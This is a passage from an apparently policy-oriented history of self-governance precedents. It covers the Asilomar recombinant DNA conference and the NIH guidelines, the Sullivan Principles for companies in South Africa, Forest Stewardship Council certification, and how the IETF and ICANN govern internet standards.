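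Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent the conference an open letter calling for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The signatories, who included molecular biologists from Harvard and MIT, did not believe their profession could regulate the work wisely on its own. Berg had reportedly invited one of them, Jonathan Beckwith, but he did not come. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

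By the second day Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, was calling for an end to the moratorium. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, feared that any detailed recommendations would become law.

On the third evening, Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on taking part. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, explained how they might have to pay for an accident. A court could find them negligent if they had not taken reasonable care, or it could apply strict liability, which does not require carelessness. An infected technician could claim workers' compensation, and the federal agency for workplace safety might step in. Dworkin remarked in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with the final word on recombinant DNA, an idea that came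 up several more times that evening. Fredrickson, who listened to the recordings, thinks the lawyers made the scientists more determined to produce their own agreement. The prospect of state regulation was already influencing them, although no legislature had yet proposed a law.

The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement, and on the last morning the participants argued over it clause by clause. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed for a vote on whether work should resume "with appropriate safeguards", and an overwhelming majority voted in favour. Shortly before lunch Berg called for a vote on the whole document. Cohen protested that he could not support something whose wording he had not seen. He, Lederberg and Watson voted against, along with one or two others. Anderson later said he voted in favour because he hadn't had time to consider all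 the issues and so could not be completely negative.

### Matching precautions to risk

The participants agreed that the more dangerous an experiment might be, the harder it should be for its products to escape. They had two ways to achieve this. Physical containment meant barriers around the work. In the guidelines that NIH later based on the Asilomar statement, it had four levels:

- P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory of the kind found in every hospital.
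- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 also required air to flow into the laboratory and not out of it.
- P4 confined all work to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through built-in gloves.

Biological containment meant using organisms that would die outside the laboratory. Brenner championed it at Asilomar, and a group of phage specialists designed a safer virus on paper overnight. The starting point for bacteria was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. Researchers could weaken it further, for example by making it dependent on nutrients scarce in nature or sensitive to sunlight and bile. NIH classified ordinary K-12 used with approved plasmids or phages as EK1, and the weakened versions as EK2 and EK3.

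Each type of experiment then received a pair of levels. These assignments relied on guesswork, because scientists had been putting off the experiments that could have measured the risk. One Asilomar panel put "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers clone random pieces of an organism's entire DNA, in its highest class of hazard. It worried most about mammalian DNA, which it thought more likely to contain something that could infect people. The result dismayed researchers who would now have to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories.

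### From a vote to a condition of funding

The Asilomar participants could not punish anyone who ignored their statement, but NIH could. Its new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The committee, then made up entirely of scientists, spent most of 1975 turning the statement into detailed guidelines. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year and later wrote the history of the conference, insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented. He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the vote. He did not wait for the environmental impact statement that federal law arguably required because, as he writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists".

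The guidelines were not law. Johnson (1982) notes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that they at first bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon adopted them and required the researchers they funded to comply. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that enforcing the guidelines through grants worked because federal agencies paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. A biologist who lost NIH money had few other sources of funding.

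Fredrickson preferred guidelines because NIH could revise them as knowledge grew and scientists accepted them more readily than regulations with formal penalties. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's objection that an agency which paid for the research had an irreconcilable conflict of interest in policing it. NIH wanted the research to succeed, but it also had a good deal to lose from a scandal.

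NIH could not use its grants to control private companies. Talbot, an NIH official, and Johnson both describe the companies' compliance as voluntary, although the National Library of Medicine says regulators compelled the few private laboratories then using the technique to comply. From 1980 companies could register their safety committees with NIH, and 51 had done so by 1983. Some also asked permission to grow more than 10 litres of recombinant bacteria at a time, which they needed to do to make insulin, growth hormone and interferon. Companies had their own reasons to cooperate, since registration was a small burden, NIH promised to protect their trade secrets, and shunning the guidelines would have strengthened the case for a law.

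### Congress and the Cambridge city council

Congress came close to passing a law on recombinant DNA research. In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Gerald Ford to extend the National Institutes of Health guidelines to all such research, and the following year a committee of federal agencies recommended legislation. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977 by Talbot's count, or 12 by Fredrickson's. The proposals ranged from halting the research until its risks were assessed to licensing researchers and laboratories.

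The threat of heavy penalties alarmed scientists, who lobbied hard against the bills. New evidence also supported them. In June 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Researchers were beginning to clone useful genes, which made the benefits easier to see. Members of Congress disagreed about whether a federal law should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules. No bill reached the floor of either house. A milder one in 1980, which would only have made companies report what they were doing, also failed.

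Local governments acted instead. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The biologist Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, opposed it and spoke to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who was already quarrelling with the university over its tax privileges. The city council held its first hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines. After a second hearing, on 7 July, it voted for a six-month moratorium. Talbot writes that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 work. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a study of how historians recorded the dispute, writes that it covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city.

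The council then appointed a board of residents to study the question. The members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and Talbot reports that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra precautions, and in February the council made these rules city law. It also set up a committee to check that laboratories complied. Several other towns, along with New York State and Maryland, passed their own laws.

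These laws bound researchers regardless of who funded them, which the NIH guidelines could not do. The board also showed that people without scientific training could reach a workable decision if they had time to question experts. Leber thinks that the press, activists and histories such as Sheldon Krimsky's turned a modest local decision into a founding myth of public participation. Krimsky, who wrote one of the standard histories of the controversy, had sat on the board. By the time the Harvard laboratory was ready, NIH had relaxed its rules so far that nobody ever used the laboratory for P3 work.

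### Two breaches and a false alarm

Cook-Deegan examines three cases in which people accused scientists of breaking the NIH guidelines, and concludes that only two were real breaches.

The first happened at UCSF, where several groups were racing rivals to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 the NIH committee approved a new plasmid, pBR322, subject to further data, but the NIH director also had to certify it before anyone could use it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had arrived from Germany six months earlier, heard about the approval second-hand by telephone and began work. He used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used it to clone the growth hormone gene.

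Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid pBR322, but the work continued until his superiors confirmed this in March. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, losing some weeks of work, and started again with another plasmid after NIH certified that one in April. The laboratory's directors announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt, which a reporter at *Science* revealed in September. The Senate held hearings, and UCSF and NIH investigated and decided on "no further action".

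The episode caused more trouble for his university when it later sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patent. Lilly argued that the researchers had relied on the forbidden plasmid and misrepresented this. A federal judge ruled against the university and questioned the findings of the 1977 investigations. An appeals court later overturned the judge's finding of misconduct but held the disputed patent claims invalid for another reason. The rule had not made the work safer, since pBR322 proved safer than the plasmid Ullrich had to use instead.

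In the Harvard case, Charles Thomas lost more than Ullrich, although he had not broken the rules. He had sat on the NIH committee and said openly that he thought the dangers were imaginary. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no signed safety agreement on file for his laboratory. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months during an investigation, which found that he had always followed the required practices. It attributed the missing paperwork to a bureaucratic muddle for which NIH, Harvard and Thomas shared the blame. Thomas had also misled Harvard's safety committee by suggesting that its slowness was holding up his grants, which Cook-Deegan calls unethical but separate from the guidelines.

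The third case was a deliberate breach. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. His university's ethics board had been considering the plan for over a year, and all four of its outside experts thought it premature. In July 1980, before the board ruled, Cline treated a woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy, both with thalassaemia, a severe inherited anaemia. He told the patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, and then used it. The board rejected his plan the day after he finished in Italy. Cline denied the experiment when an NIH ethicist asked him about rumours of it. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October.

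Cline had broken both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the rules that protect human subjects, and Cook-Deegan considers the second breach far more serious. Cline resigned as head of his department. NIH ended several of his grants early, and for three years he had to attach its investigation report to new applications for funding and for certain kinds of research. He remained a scientist, but his name became notorious among molecular biologists. The treatment was very unlikely to have helped either patient.

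NIH could act on an experiment in Israel and Italy because federal money had helped create the DNA and UCLA had signed an agreement on human subjects. It had no comparable power over a privately funded researcher. Detection was also haphazard. Journalists exposed both real breaches, and a campaign group's request for documents set off the false alarm.

### Relaxing the rules

The 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for revising them, and they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while the evidence of danger weakened. In December 1978 NIH issued a new version that lowered the containment levels and exempted the safest experiments. In return, the government expanded the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. Each university's safety committee had to include at least two people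 from outside the institution.

NIH then loosened the rules about every three months. In July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of recombinant DNA experiments. A few months earlier, Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist who had attended, had proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no punishments. The committee first leaned towards a version of this, but in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions that took NIH money.

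By then the original danger looked small, and in 1984 the committee turned to gene therapy, the field in which Cline had acted without permission. A working group under Walters drew up more than a hundred questions for researchers to answer before they could put new genes into patients.

### Whether Asilomar worked

Walters, who praises the conference, estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed research by two or three years at most. Scientists largely followed the rules, including many who were not bound by them, and there was no epidemic. But we cannot conclude that the precautions prevented one, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared. Fredrickson says that a fair judgment has to be based on what the participants could have known in 1975. By that standard a pause was sensible, because the delay was short and the people who best understood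 the technique could not rule out serious harm.

Yi places the historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut among the critics who think the Asilomar participants treated risk as a technical matter and excluded wider ethical and social concerns, as well as the people the technology might affect. In Hurlbut's view, later scientists learned from Asilomar that experts should decide which dangers count before the public and lawmakers respond.

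Much of the record supports him. The participants did not discuss the Science for the People letter, and they talked about escaping bacteria while Stanford was seeking a patent that would help create an industry. Krimsky has suggested that Berg could have asked health organisations to nominate participants, issued an open call for papers, and sought out environmental groups and people concerned with workplace safety. He concedes that the organisers might then have lost control of the agenda. They might also have failed to agree on anything in three and a half days.

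Asilomar's narrow guest list also hurt the scientists. Fredrickson later thought that, given another chance, the molecular biologists would surely have invited other disciplines, above all experts on infection, who knew how hard it would be to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Without them, the conference produced rules that were stricter than necessary, and NIH spent years undoing them. The public soon gained a say through hearings, lawsuits, the Cambridge council and finally seats on the NIH committee, all of which depended on government. Asilomar worked well as a way to pause research briefly and agree on precautions, but badly as a way to decide who should be consulted, and it never had to punish anyone.

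The reputation of the 1975 Asilomar conference outlasted the rules. Biologists have invoked it in later pauses of their own, and AI researchers met at the same conference centre in 2017 to write a set of principles. In February 2025 about 300 people gathered there for the fiftieth anniversary, under the title "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers invited a broader mix of people than Berg had, and the agenda ranged from dangerous pathogens and artificial cells to the use of AI in biology. Groups of participants wrote separate appeals, which they called entreaties, and each person chose which to sign. The participants did not agree on a new moratorium or common rules.

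## Codes that campaigners wrote for companies, 1977–2026

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who wrote rules for their own laboratories, campaigners write rules for companies and cannot enforce them by revoking a licence or cancelling a grant. Since the 1970s they have sought help from people the companies need, mainly shareholders and customers. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, published a workplace code for US companies in South Africa in 1977. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which lets wood from approved forests carry a label, followed in 1993.

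### Sullivan's code for companies in South Africa

By 1972 nearly 300 American companies had subsidiaries or affiliates in South Africa, where apartheid laws separated people by race, denied black people the vote and reserved many skilled jobs for whites. One of those companies, General Motors, had invited Sullivan onto its board after activists demanded black directors. At his first meeting, in May 1971, he supported a bishop's resolution that the company leave South Africa. The resolution won 1.29% of the votes. The sociologist Seidman (2003) writes in *Monitoring Multinationals* that Sullivan moved from calling for withdrawal to calling for reform over the next five years.

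In January 1976 he invited the heads of IBM and General Motors and 17 other executives to help him design a code. They saw little need to involve unions or anti-apartheid groups. Twelve companies signed the first version, which had six principles, listed in Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles* and elsewhere:

- no segregation in eating, washing and work areas
- equal and fair employment practices
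- equal pay for equal or comparable work
- training to prepare black employees for better jobs
- more black, mixed-race and Asian supervisors
- better housing, schooling and health care for employees outside work

At the executives' insistence, none of this required a company to break South African law. Several large companies apparently refused to accept a clause on recognising unions, so the first version had none. Sullivan later added demands, and by 1985 signatories had to support workers' freedom of association and work to end the apartheid laws.

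### How the grades got their force

Sullivan had no way to punish companies that ignored him until students and investors supplied one. In June 1976 police fired on a student demonstration in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg, and set off a national uprising. By the following spring American students were occupying university buildings to demand that their universities sell shares in companies with South African operations. Harvard compromised in 1977 by deciding to keep shares in these companies only if they could show they were promoting reform, and Sullivan's new code was the only measure available. Other universities, pension funds, cities and state legislatures adopted similar policies. Bryn Mawr College, for example, based a 1985 plan for selling shares on whether companies complied with the code.

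These investors needed to know how well each company was following the code. Sullivan had hired Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to report on the signatories as a group. The firm now began to publish a grade for each one. In October 1981 it rated 58% of the subsidiaries that returned its questionnaire as making progress or good progress, and told the other 42% to become more active.

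By the end of 1977, 78 companies were reporting on their progress. Counts for the mid-1980s differ. Seidman gives 112 signatories in 1985, out of 250 American companies in South Africa, while Reid Weedon, who ran the grading at Arthur D. Little, put the number at nearly 150 in the Los Angeles Times article *More U.S. Firms Join Opposition to Apartheid*. Between 20 and 25 companies had signed since the previous October, compared with nine in the year before, and Weedon thought many were reacting to bills in Congress. In *The (Sullivan) Statement of Principles* (1984), Sullivan urged Congress to make the code mandatory, with penalties that included the loss of government contracts.

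Studies at the time suggested that a change in a company's rating did little to its share price. Even so, many head offices linked their South African managers' bonuses to the rating. Seidman stresses that the pressure came through institutions with large shareholdings, since one student with a few shares could have achieved very little. She also thinks companies accepted tougher versions of the code because activists kept rejecting it and demanding complete withdrawal, which made signing look moderate.

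### Why Sullivan gave up on it

The companies paid Arthur D. Little about $18,000 a month to grade them, and they supplied nearly all the information it used. The firm did no research of its own in South Africa and never questioned the companies' workers or their unions. Auditors fully checked the figures for only one of the principles, which covered spending on projects in black communities. Managers could not see exactly how the firm calculated a grade, but by the early 1980s they had worked out that donations raised it. They competed to pay for classrooms and ambulances, and nobody measured whether these did any good.

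A company could therefore get a high grade without recognising a union. The *List of Signatory Companies by Rating Category* from October 1985 has Hewlett-Packard in the top group, although the company said it had never recognised one anywhere. When researchers asked black South African union activists about the Sullivan Principles in the mid-1980s, the usual answer was "The what?" The share of supervisors who were not white rose from 3% in 1977 to 16% in 1993, but Seidman found no evidence that signatories narrowed the gap between black and white wages. Companies also used their grades to argue against leaving South Africa. In a 1985 survey by Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of big business, most large companies with operations there pointed to their high ratings.

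In May 1985 Sullivan gave the South African government two years to abolish apartheid. It did not, and on 3 June 1987 he asked the nearly 200 American companies still there to leave within nine months. He also asked for a US trade embargo. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*, he still called the principles "a catalyst for change", but said that black South Africans were still denied the vote and basic rights. Allan Murray of Mobil, co-chairman of a council of 104 chief executives, said they would have to "carry out the Sullivan Principles without Sullivan". The council regretted his decision and promised to keep following the principles.

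Many companies were leaving anyway. More than 100 had sold their South African subsidiaries in the previous 18 months, as the economy worsened and political pressure grew. The grading continued until 1994 but lost funding, independence and public attention. Sullivan's code could improve canteens and pay, but it could not extend the vote, which he had come to want from it.

### The Forest Stewardship Council

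At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a treaty to stop tropical deforestation. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began the next year as a private alternative. It now has more than 1,200 members in over 90 countries, divided into three chambers for environmental, social and economic interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, so neither timber companies nor environmental groups can pass a rule on their own. Members elect the board and vote on motions at a general assembly. At the October 2025 assembly in Panama, they passed 16 of the 36 motions that reached a vote, according to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

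Governments have no chamber, but they have helped the label. Mexico's environment ministry promoted certification in the 1990s and early 2000s because it lacked the staff to enforce its forest rules. American and European laws against importing illegal timber also give exporters a reason to seek a certificate that shows where their wood came from.

FSC writes the standards and requires the independent auditors who check compliance to be accredited. An auditor inspects a forest before issuing a five-year certificate, then again every year. An owner who does not correct a failing promptly can lose the certificate. Five logging concessions in the Peruvian Amazon had their certificates suspended between 2009 and 2014.

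A second kind of certificate, called chain of custody, covers the manufacturers, processors and traders who handle the wood after it leaves the forest. There were 68,037 of these in 2025. If a furniture chain decides to sell only labelled tables, because its customers ask for them or because it fears a campaign outside its shops, its suppliers must buy from certified sawmills, which in turn need logs from certified forests. A forest owner who fails the audit loses the sale. This works even if customers know nothing about forestry, as long as they prefer the label or put enough pressure on the retailer to require it.

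Owners have to weigh that against the cost of audits and better record-keeping. In Peru, they may also have to put workers on the payroll with health benefits, which is uncommon in uncertified logging there.

### Whether the label protects forests

The label's effect is hard to measure because owners who already manage their forests well are the most likely to apply. Comparing certified forests with all others would credit the label with what these owners were doing anyway. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, tried to correct for this in Mexico. They used satellite images to measure clearing from 2001 to 2012 in 3,010 forest units, 64 of which held an FSC certificate at some point. They matched the certified units with uncertified ones in the same region that had similar size, terrain and other features. Then they checked whether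 clearing changed within a unit during the years it was certified, after allowing for changes that affected all units in a given year.

Blackman and colleagues found that FSC certification had no detectable effect on deforestation, and they reached the same conclusion in the published version (2018). The result held in both the north and the south, and when they looked only at the first five-year certificate. The study could have missed a modest benefit, since 64 units is a small group and the average unit was already losing only about 0.1% of its area a year. It also did not measure working conditions, wildlife or damage that leaves the tree canopy in place, but stopping tropical deforestation was one of the main reasons for founding FSC.

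In *Forest concessions and eco-certifications in the Peruvian Amazon* (2023), Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues studied 525 logging concessions, 34 of them certified between 2006 and 2013, and found that certification had no significant effect on forest loss either. They point out that a label changes nothing if most of the companies that sign up already meet its standard. It could even increase logging if advertising their existing good practice lets those companies sell more wood.

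Other evidence is more favourable. Rana and Sills (2024), in *Inviting oversight*, found less forest loss in certified parts of the Brazilian Amazon, though the result was not fully robust across regions. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, published in *Nature* in 2024, concerns hunting, which increases when logging roads open up remote forest. Certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out rangers, so large mammals could plausibly benefit even where tree cover does not change.

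Studies that compare whole countries disagree. FSC's annual report cites one by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko, covering 70 countries from 2000 to 2021, which found that certification helped maintain or increase forest cover. *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, 2026) found no sign that countries with more certified forest lost less of their tree canopy between 2013 and 2023. Clearing elsewhere in a country can hide any gain in its certified forests when only national totals are compared. A review for the Green Climate Fund, an international fund for climate projects in developing countries, found too few impact evaluations of certification and called for more rigorous ones.

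FSC certified 171.4 million hectares in 2025, about 4% of the world's forest, and less than 8% of that area was tropical. The total had been about 231 million hectares before FSC suspended its certificates in Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. Its larger rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), covered about 300 million hectares in 2023. Some forests hold both certificates. After correcting for this overlap, Taylor and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the world's forest was certified under at least one scheme in 2019.

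### Letting companies help write the rules

Companies took part in writing both codes. The Sullivan code gave them no formal vote, but they kept union recognition out of the first version and paid the firm that graded them. In the FSC, companies have a third of the votes, and environmental and social groups have the rest. This gives campaigners a lasting say over the rules, which the anti-apartheid groups never had under the Sullivan code, and gives companies a reason to stay when they lose a vote.

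Critics and supporters disagree about how strict the resulting rules are in practice. One clue is the corrections that auditors demand before they issue or renew a certificate. In another study, Blackman and colleagues examined more than 1,000 of these demands to 35 Mexican forest units and found that most concerned minor procedural matters. But they also cite a study of 129 certified operations in 21 countries, which found that most demands required real changes on the ground. FSC's efforts to protect large areas of undisturbed forest have been slow. After pilot projects in four countries, its staff concluded that the approach was too laborious to extend and proposed a different one.

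PEFC limits how much FSC can require, because a forest owner who finds FSC too demanding can apply for PEFC's label instead. PEFC's strictness is also in dispute. Friends of the Earth complained to the UK's advertising watchdog about PEFC's claims after investigating certified Malaysian timber, which the group linked to deforestation and violations of indigenous people's rights. Speare-Cole (2026) reports in *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* that PEFC agreed to revise the claims.

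### When pressure from buyers works

Seidman notes that boycotts are plausible when the brand is visible but much harder when people object to a component of another product. Campaigns against Gap, which sells clothes to students, worked much better than campaigns against Wal-Mart, whose customers may care more about price.

The supply has to be traceable so that buyers can tell good conduct from bad. In Peru, state inspectors found that about 60% of the timber they checked was illegal, and some companies falsified the papers showing its origin. FSC investigates suspicious supply chains and launched a digital tracking system in 2025, but most certificate holders do not yet have to use it. Sullivan's graders had a worse problem, because they depended on what the companies told them. Anyone who rates companies from outside, as some groups now do with AI developers, needs information that those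 companies do not control.

Buyers also need an affordable substitute. A university could sell its General Motors shares and buy others, but a builder who wants certified tropical hardwood may not find enough of it. A customer whose work depends on one supplier will put up with a lot before switching.

Even when all this holds, the pressure works only on companies whose customers or owners care. Weedon described a manager in South Africa who had raised his company's Sullivan grade from the bottom to the top. The next day the American parent announced that it had sold the business to a South African conglomerate, and the new owners told him to stop running it as a charity.

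## Internet standards and the people who keep them, 1986–2026

Private bodies wrote the internet's basic standards and still maintain them, which makes the internet an obvious precedent for people who want to govern technology without states or companies. A company whose machines stop following these standards can no longer exchange data with anyone else, and nobody has to inspect it or vote on a penalty. By comparison, a company that gave up the Sullivan code lost its grade and perhaps some shareholders.

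The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) keeps the list of top-level domains, such as .com and .org. Five regional registries hand out the numerical addresses that identify machines, and the non-profit Spamhaus publishes lists of addresses that send junk mail.

### From draft to standard

The IETF began in 1986 and grew out of research funded by the US government. It has no membership and charges no dues, though people pay to attend its meetings. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) describes the organization's basic unit as the individual rather than the company, government or interest group. The IETF (2025) counted 8,590 people who wrote drafts, posted to its mailing lists or registered for its meetings in 2025.

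A proposal becomes a standard in stages, which David Kristol's *HTTP Cookies* and other accounts describe:

- Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, a working document that sets out the proposal.
- A working group adopts the draft, argues about it in public, mostly by email, and asks its authors for revisions.
- The group's chair issues a "last call" for remaining objections.
- The Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of senior participants who each oversee a technical area, reviews the text and issues another last call to the whole IETF.
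- If the committee approves, an editor publishes the text as a numbered RFC, short for "Request for Comments". Nobody alters an RFC after publication, so a correction needs a new one.

A specification first becomes a Proposed Standard. To become a full Internet Standard, it must be mature and widely adopted, and according to *IETF protocol suite for the Internet of Things* (2020), several independently built versions must be able to exchange data.

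Few drafts become RFCs. In 2025, participants submitted 3,274 drafts and the IETF published 208 RFCs. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median time from first draft to RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. Drafts were revised more often over that period but did not get longer.

### Deciding without a vote

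IETF working groups do not vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, gives the practical reason that an organisation without members cannot say who would be entitled to vote. The chair instead looks for rough consensus, which means that the group has seriously considered every technical objection and has either fixed the problem or explained why it is worth living with. To gauge opinion in a room, a chair sometimes asks the supporters of each option to hum.

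Resnick gives two examples of how rough consensus differs from majority rule. In the first, 100 people support a new protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In the second, a handful of experts agree on a design, except for one who prefers an algorithm that suits a particular piece of hardware. The others explain why they are keeping the older, well-tested one. The objector then gets 100 people to write in, mostly colleagues from the same company, some of them in sales and marketing. The chair asks each for a technical reason and gets no replies. Resnick thinks the chair can still declare rough consensus for the experts' design.

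The rule makes it hard for a company to win by sending more people, but it doesn't stop a company from supplying the experts. It also gives the chair a lot of discretion, although participants can appeal. Resnick complained that groups had drifted towards counting heads despite the rule.

### Who employs the engineers

McQuistin and colleagues collected the employers listed by RFC authors since 2001, which were available for about 80% of them. In 2020, about 12% of authors worked for Cisco, which makes networking equipment, 7.1% for its Chinese competitor Huawei and 3.8% for Google. Another 13.6% worked for universities and similar institutions, and 2% were consultants. Most of the others came from industry. The ten largest employers accounted for 35.4% of authors, up from 25.6% in 2001.

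*Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) traced participants to 6,940 organisations between 2001 and 2023. The number of organisations taking part had levelled off, and fewer of them were writing drafts and RFCs. In slides presented in July 2025, Zhang and colleagues described the concentration of participation as very roughly stable.

Company employees wrote even the IETF's statements of principle. Alvestrand worked for Cisco when he wrote the mission statement, and Resnick worked for Qualcomm, a chip maker, when he wrote about consensus. An employer doesn't necessarily dictate what its engineers say, and Doty (2021), in *Analyzing IETF Data*, stresses the difference between individuals and organisations. No company comes close to a majority. Competition is also a safeguard, since Cisco's engineers have good reason to object to a standard that favours Huawei,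 but it protects less when all the large companies want the same thing.

The nominating committee that fills the IETF's leadership posts has some protection from capture, because its ten voting members are drawn by lot from volunteers who have taken part regularly, and no more than two may have the same employer.

A company can also build something first and ask for a standard later. Google designed a protocol called QUIC, which speeds up web connections, and could deploy it without anyone's agreement because it controlled both a popular browser and the servers at the other end. It took QUIC to the IETF afterwards, as it had done with the protocol that became HTTP/2. Welzl, Oepen and colleagues, in *Collaboration in the IETF*, ask whether collaboration is still real when large companies "shoot first, discuss later". The collaboration on QUIC was real, since the working group spent five years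 on it and replaced Google's encryption with the IETF's before publishing the standard in 2021.

### Where the money comes from

The Internet Society, a non-profit founded in 1992, is the IETF's organisational home and largest funder. Between January and November 2025 it gave the IETF $7.3 million in cash and $1.2 million for its endowment, together about 47% of the IETF's $18.1 million income, according to the IETF Administration LLC's *Statement of Activity* (2025). Meeting fees brought in $2.6 million and cash sponsorship $1.5 million. Cisco donated network equipment worth about $919,000. The IETF (2026) budgeted for $14.0 million of income and $13.4 million of spending in 2026.

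The Internet Society controls the Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org and collects a yearly fee for every .org name. The registry supplied $58.0 million of the society's $66.2 million revenue in 2025 (Internet Society, 2026). Much of the IETF's budget therefore comes indirectly from the charities, clubs and other groups that use .org addresses. This money gives governments and equipment makers little hold over the IETF, but it depends on one registry, which needs a contract with ICANN to operate. In July 2026, *IETF LLC Report to ISOC Board* (Kühne, 2026) listed, among the risks on a new register, the possibility that the Internet Society could no longer fund the IETF.

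### Saying no to police and banks

The IETF has turned down both governments and industry. In 1999 its participants debated whether to build wiretapping into standards for internet telephone calls, since US law already required phone companies to make their networks tappable. In 2000 it decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards.

In 2016 a US banking group asked the IETF working group on TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, to keep an old method in the next version. Banks used it to decrypt and monitor traffic inside their own data centres. The working group refused because the method would let anyone who later stole a server's key read old recordings of its traffic. The new version came out in 2018 without it. A European standards body then published a variant that did what the banks wanted. People who lose an argument at the IETF can take their proposal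 elsewhere, but they still have to persuade others to use it.

### Why people follow a standard nobody enforces

Alvestrand states that the IETF does not try to mandate or police its standards. A standard is an agreement that anyone who claims to follow it will do what the document describes. The penalty for departing from it is incompatibility with other people's equipment. Two computers can exchange data only if both break it into packets, label the packets and put them back together in the same way. If a manufacturer sells a phone that labels packets differently, the phone won't load a website, and customers will return it.

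Interoperability, the ability of separately made systems to work together, is a good way to enforce a rule when everyone else already follows it, a breach shows up in the connection, and the party in breach needs that connection. The IETF cannot punish a company that encrypts its messages correctly and then sells what customers wrote, because the data still arrives.

The first condition has slowed the adoption of IPv6, the current version of the protocol that gives every machine its address. The older version, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person. The IETF published IPv6 in 1998 with a practically unlimited supply. But machines that use only IPv6 cannot exchange data directly with machines that use only IPv4, so most operators have to run both or pay for translation between them.

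Operators that ran short of IPv4 addresses could put many customers behind a single address, using equipment that tracks which reply belongs to which customer. This was cheaper than moving to IPv6. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), published by APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, points out that older providers had already invested heavily in IPv4 and wanted a return. New companies had less invested in it, and one of them, the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, built its network around IPv6.

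The share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10% (Ford 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). It had passed 40% in April 2022 (Ford 2022, *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone*). IPv6 use had reached 73% in France and 72% in India, but 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. APNIC, which weights its measurements by each country's number of internet users, put the world figure at 42%.

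IPv6's share of traffic can look even lower. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, noted that it was only about 10% at a large exchange in Seattle where networks connect to each other. But exchanges undercount IPv6 because Google, Meta and other large IPv6 users keep copies of popular content inside internet providers' own networks.

After 28 years, about half of users have moved to IPv6, although almost nobody disputes the technical case for it. People who abandon IPv4 lose interoperability with those who still rely on it, so the need for interoperability that protects an established standard also hinders its replacement.

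### The list that ICANN keeps

ICANN, a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, decides what goes in the root zone, the master list of internet address endings such as .org. When someone types an address ending in .org, their computer uses this list to find out which organisation holds the directory of .org names. If ICANN removed an ending, every website and email address that used it would gradually stop working, even though the machines behind them were still running.

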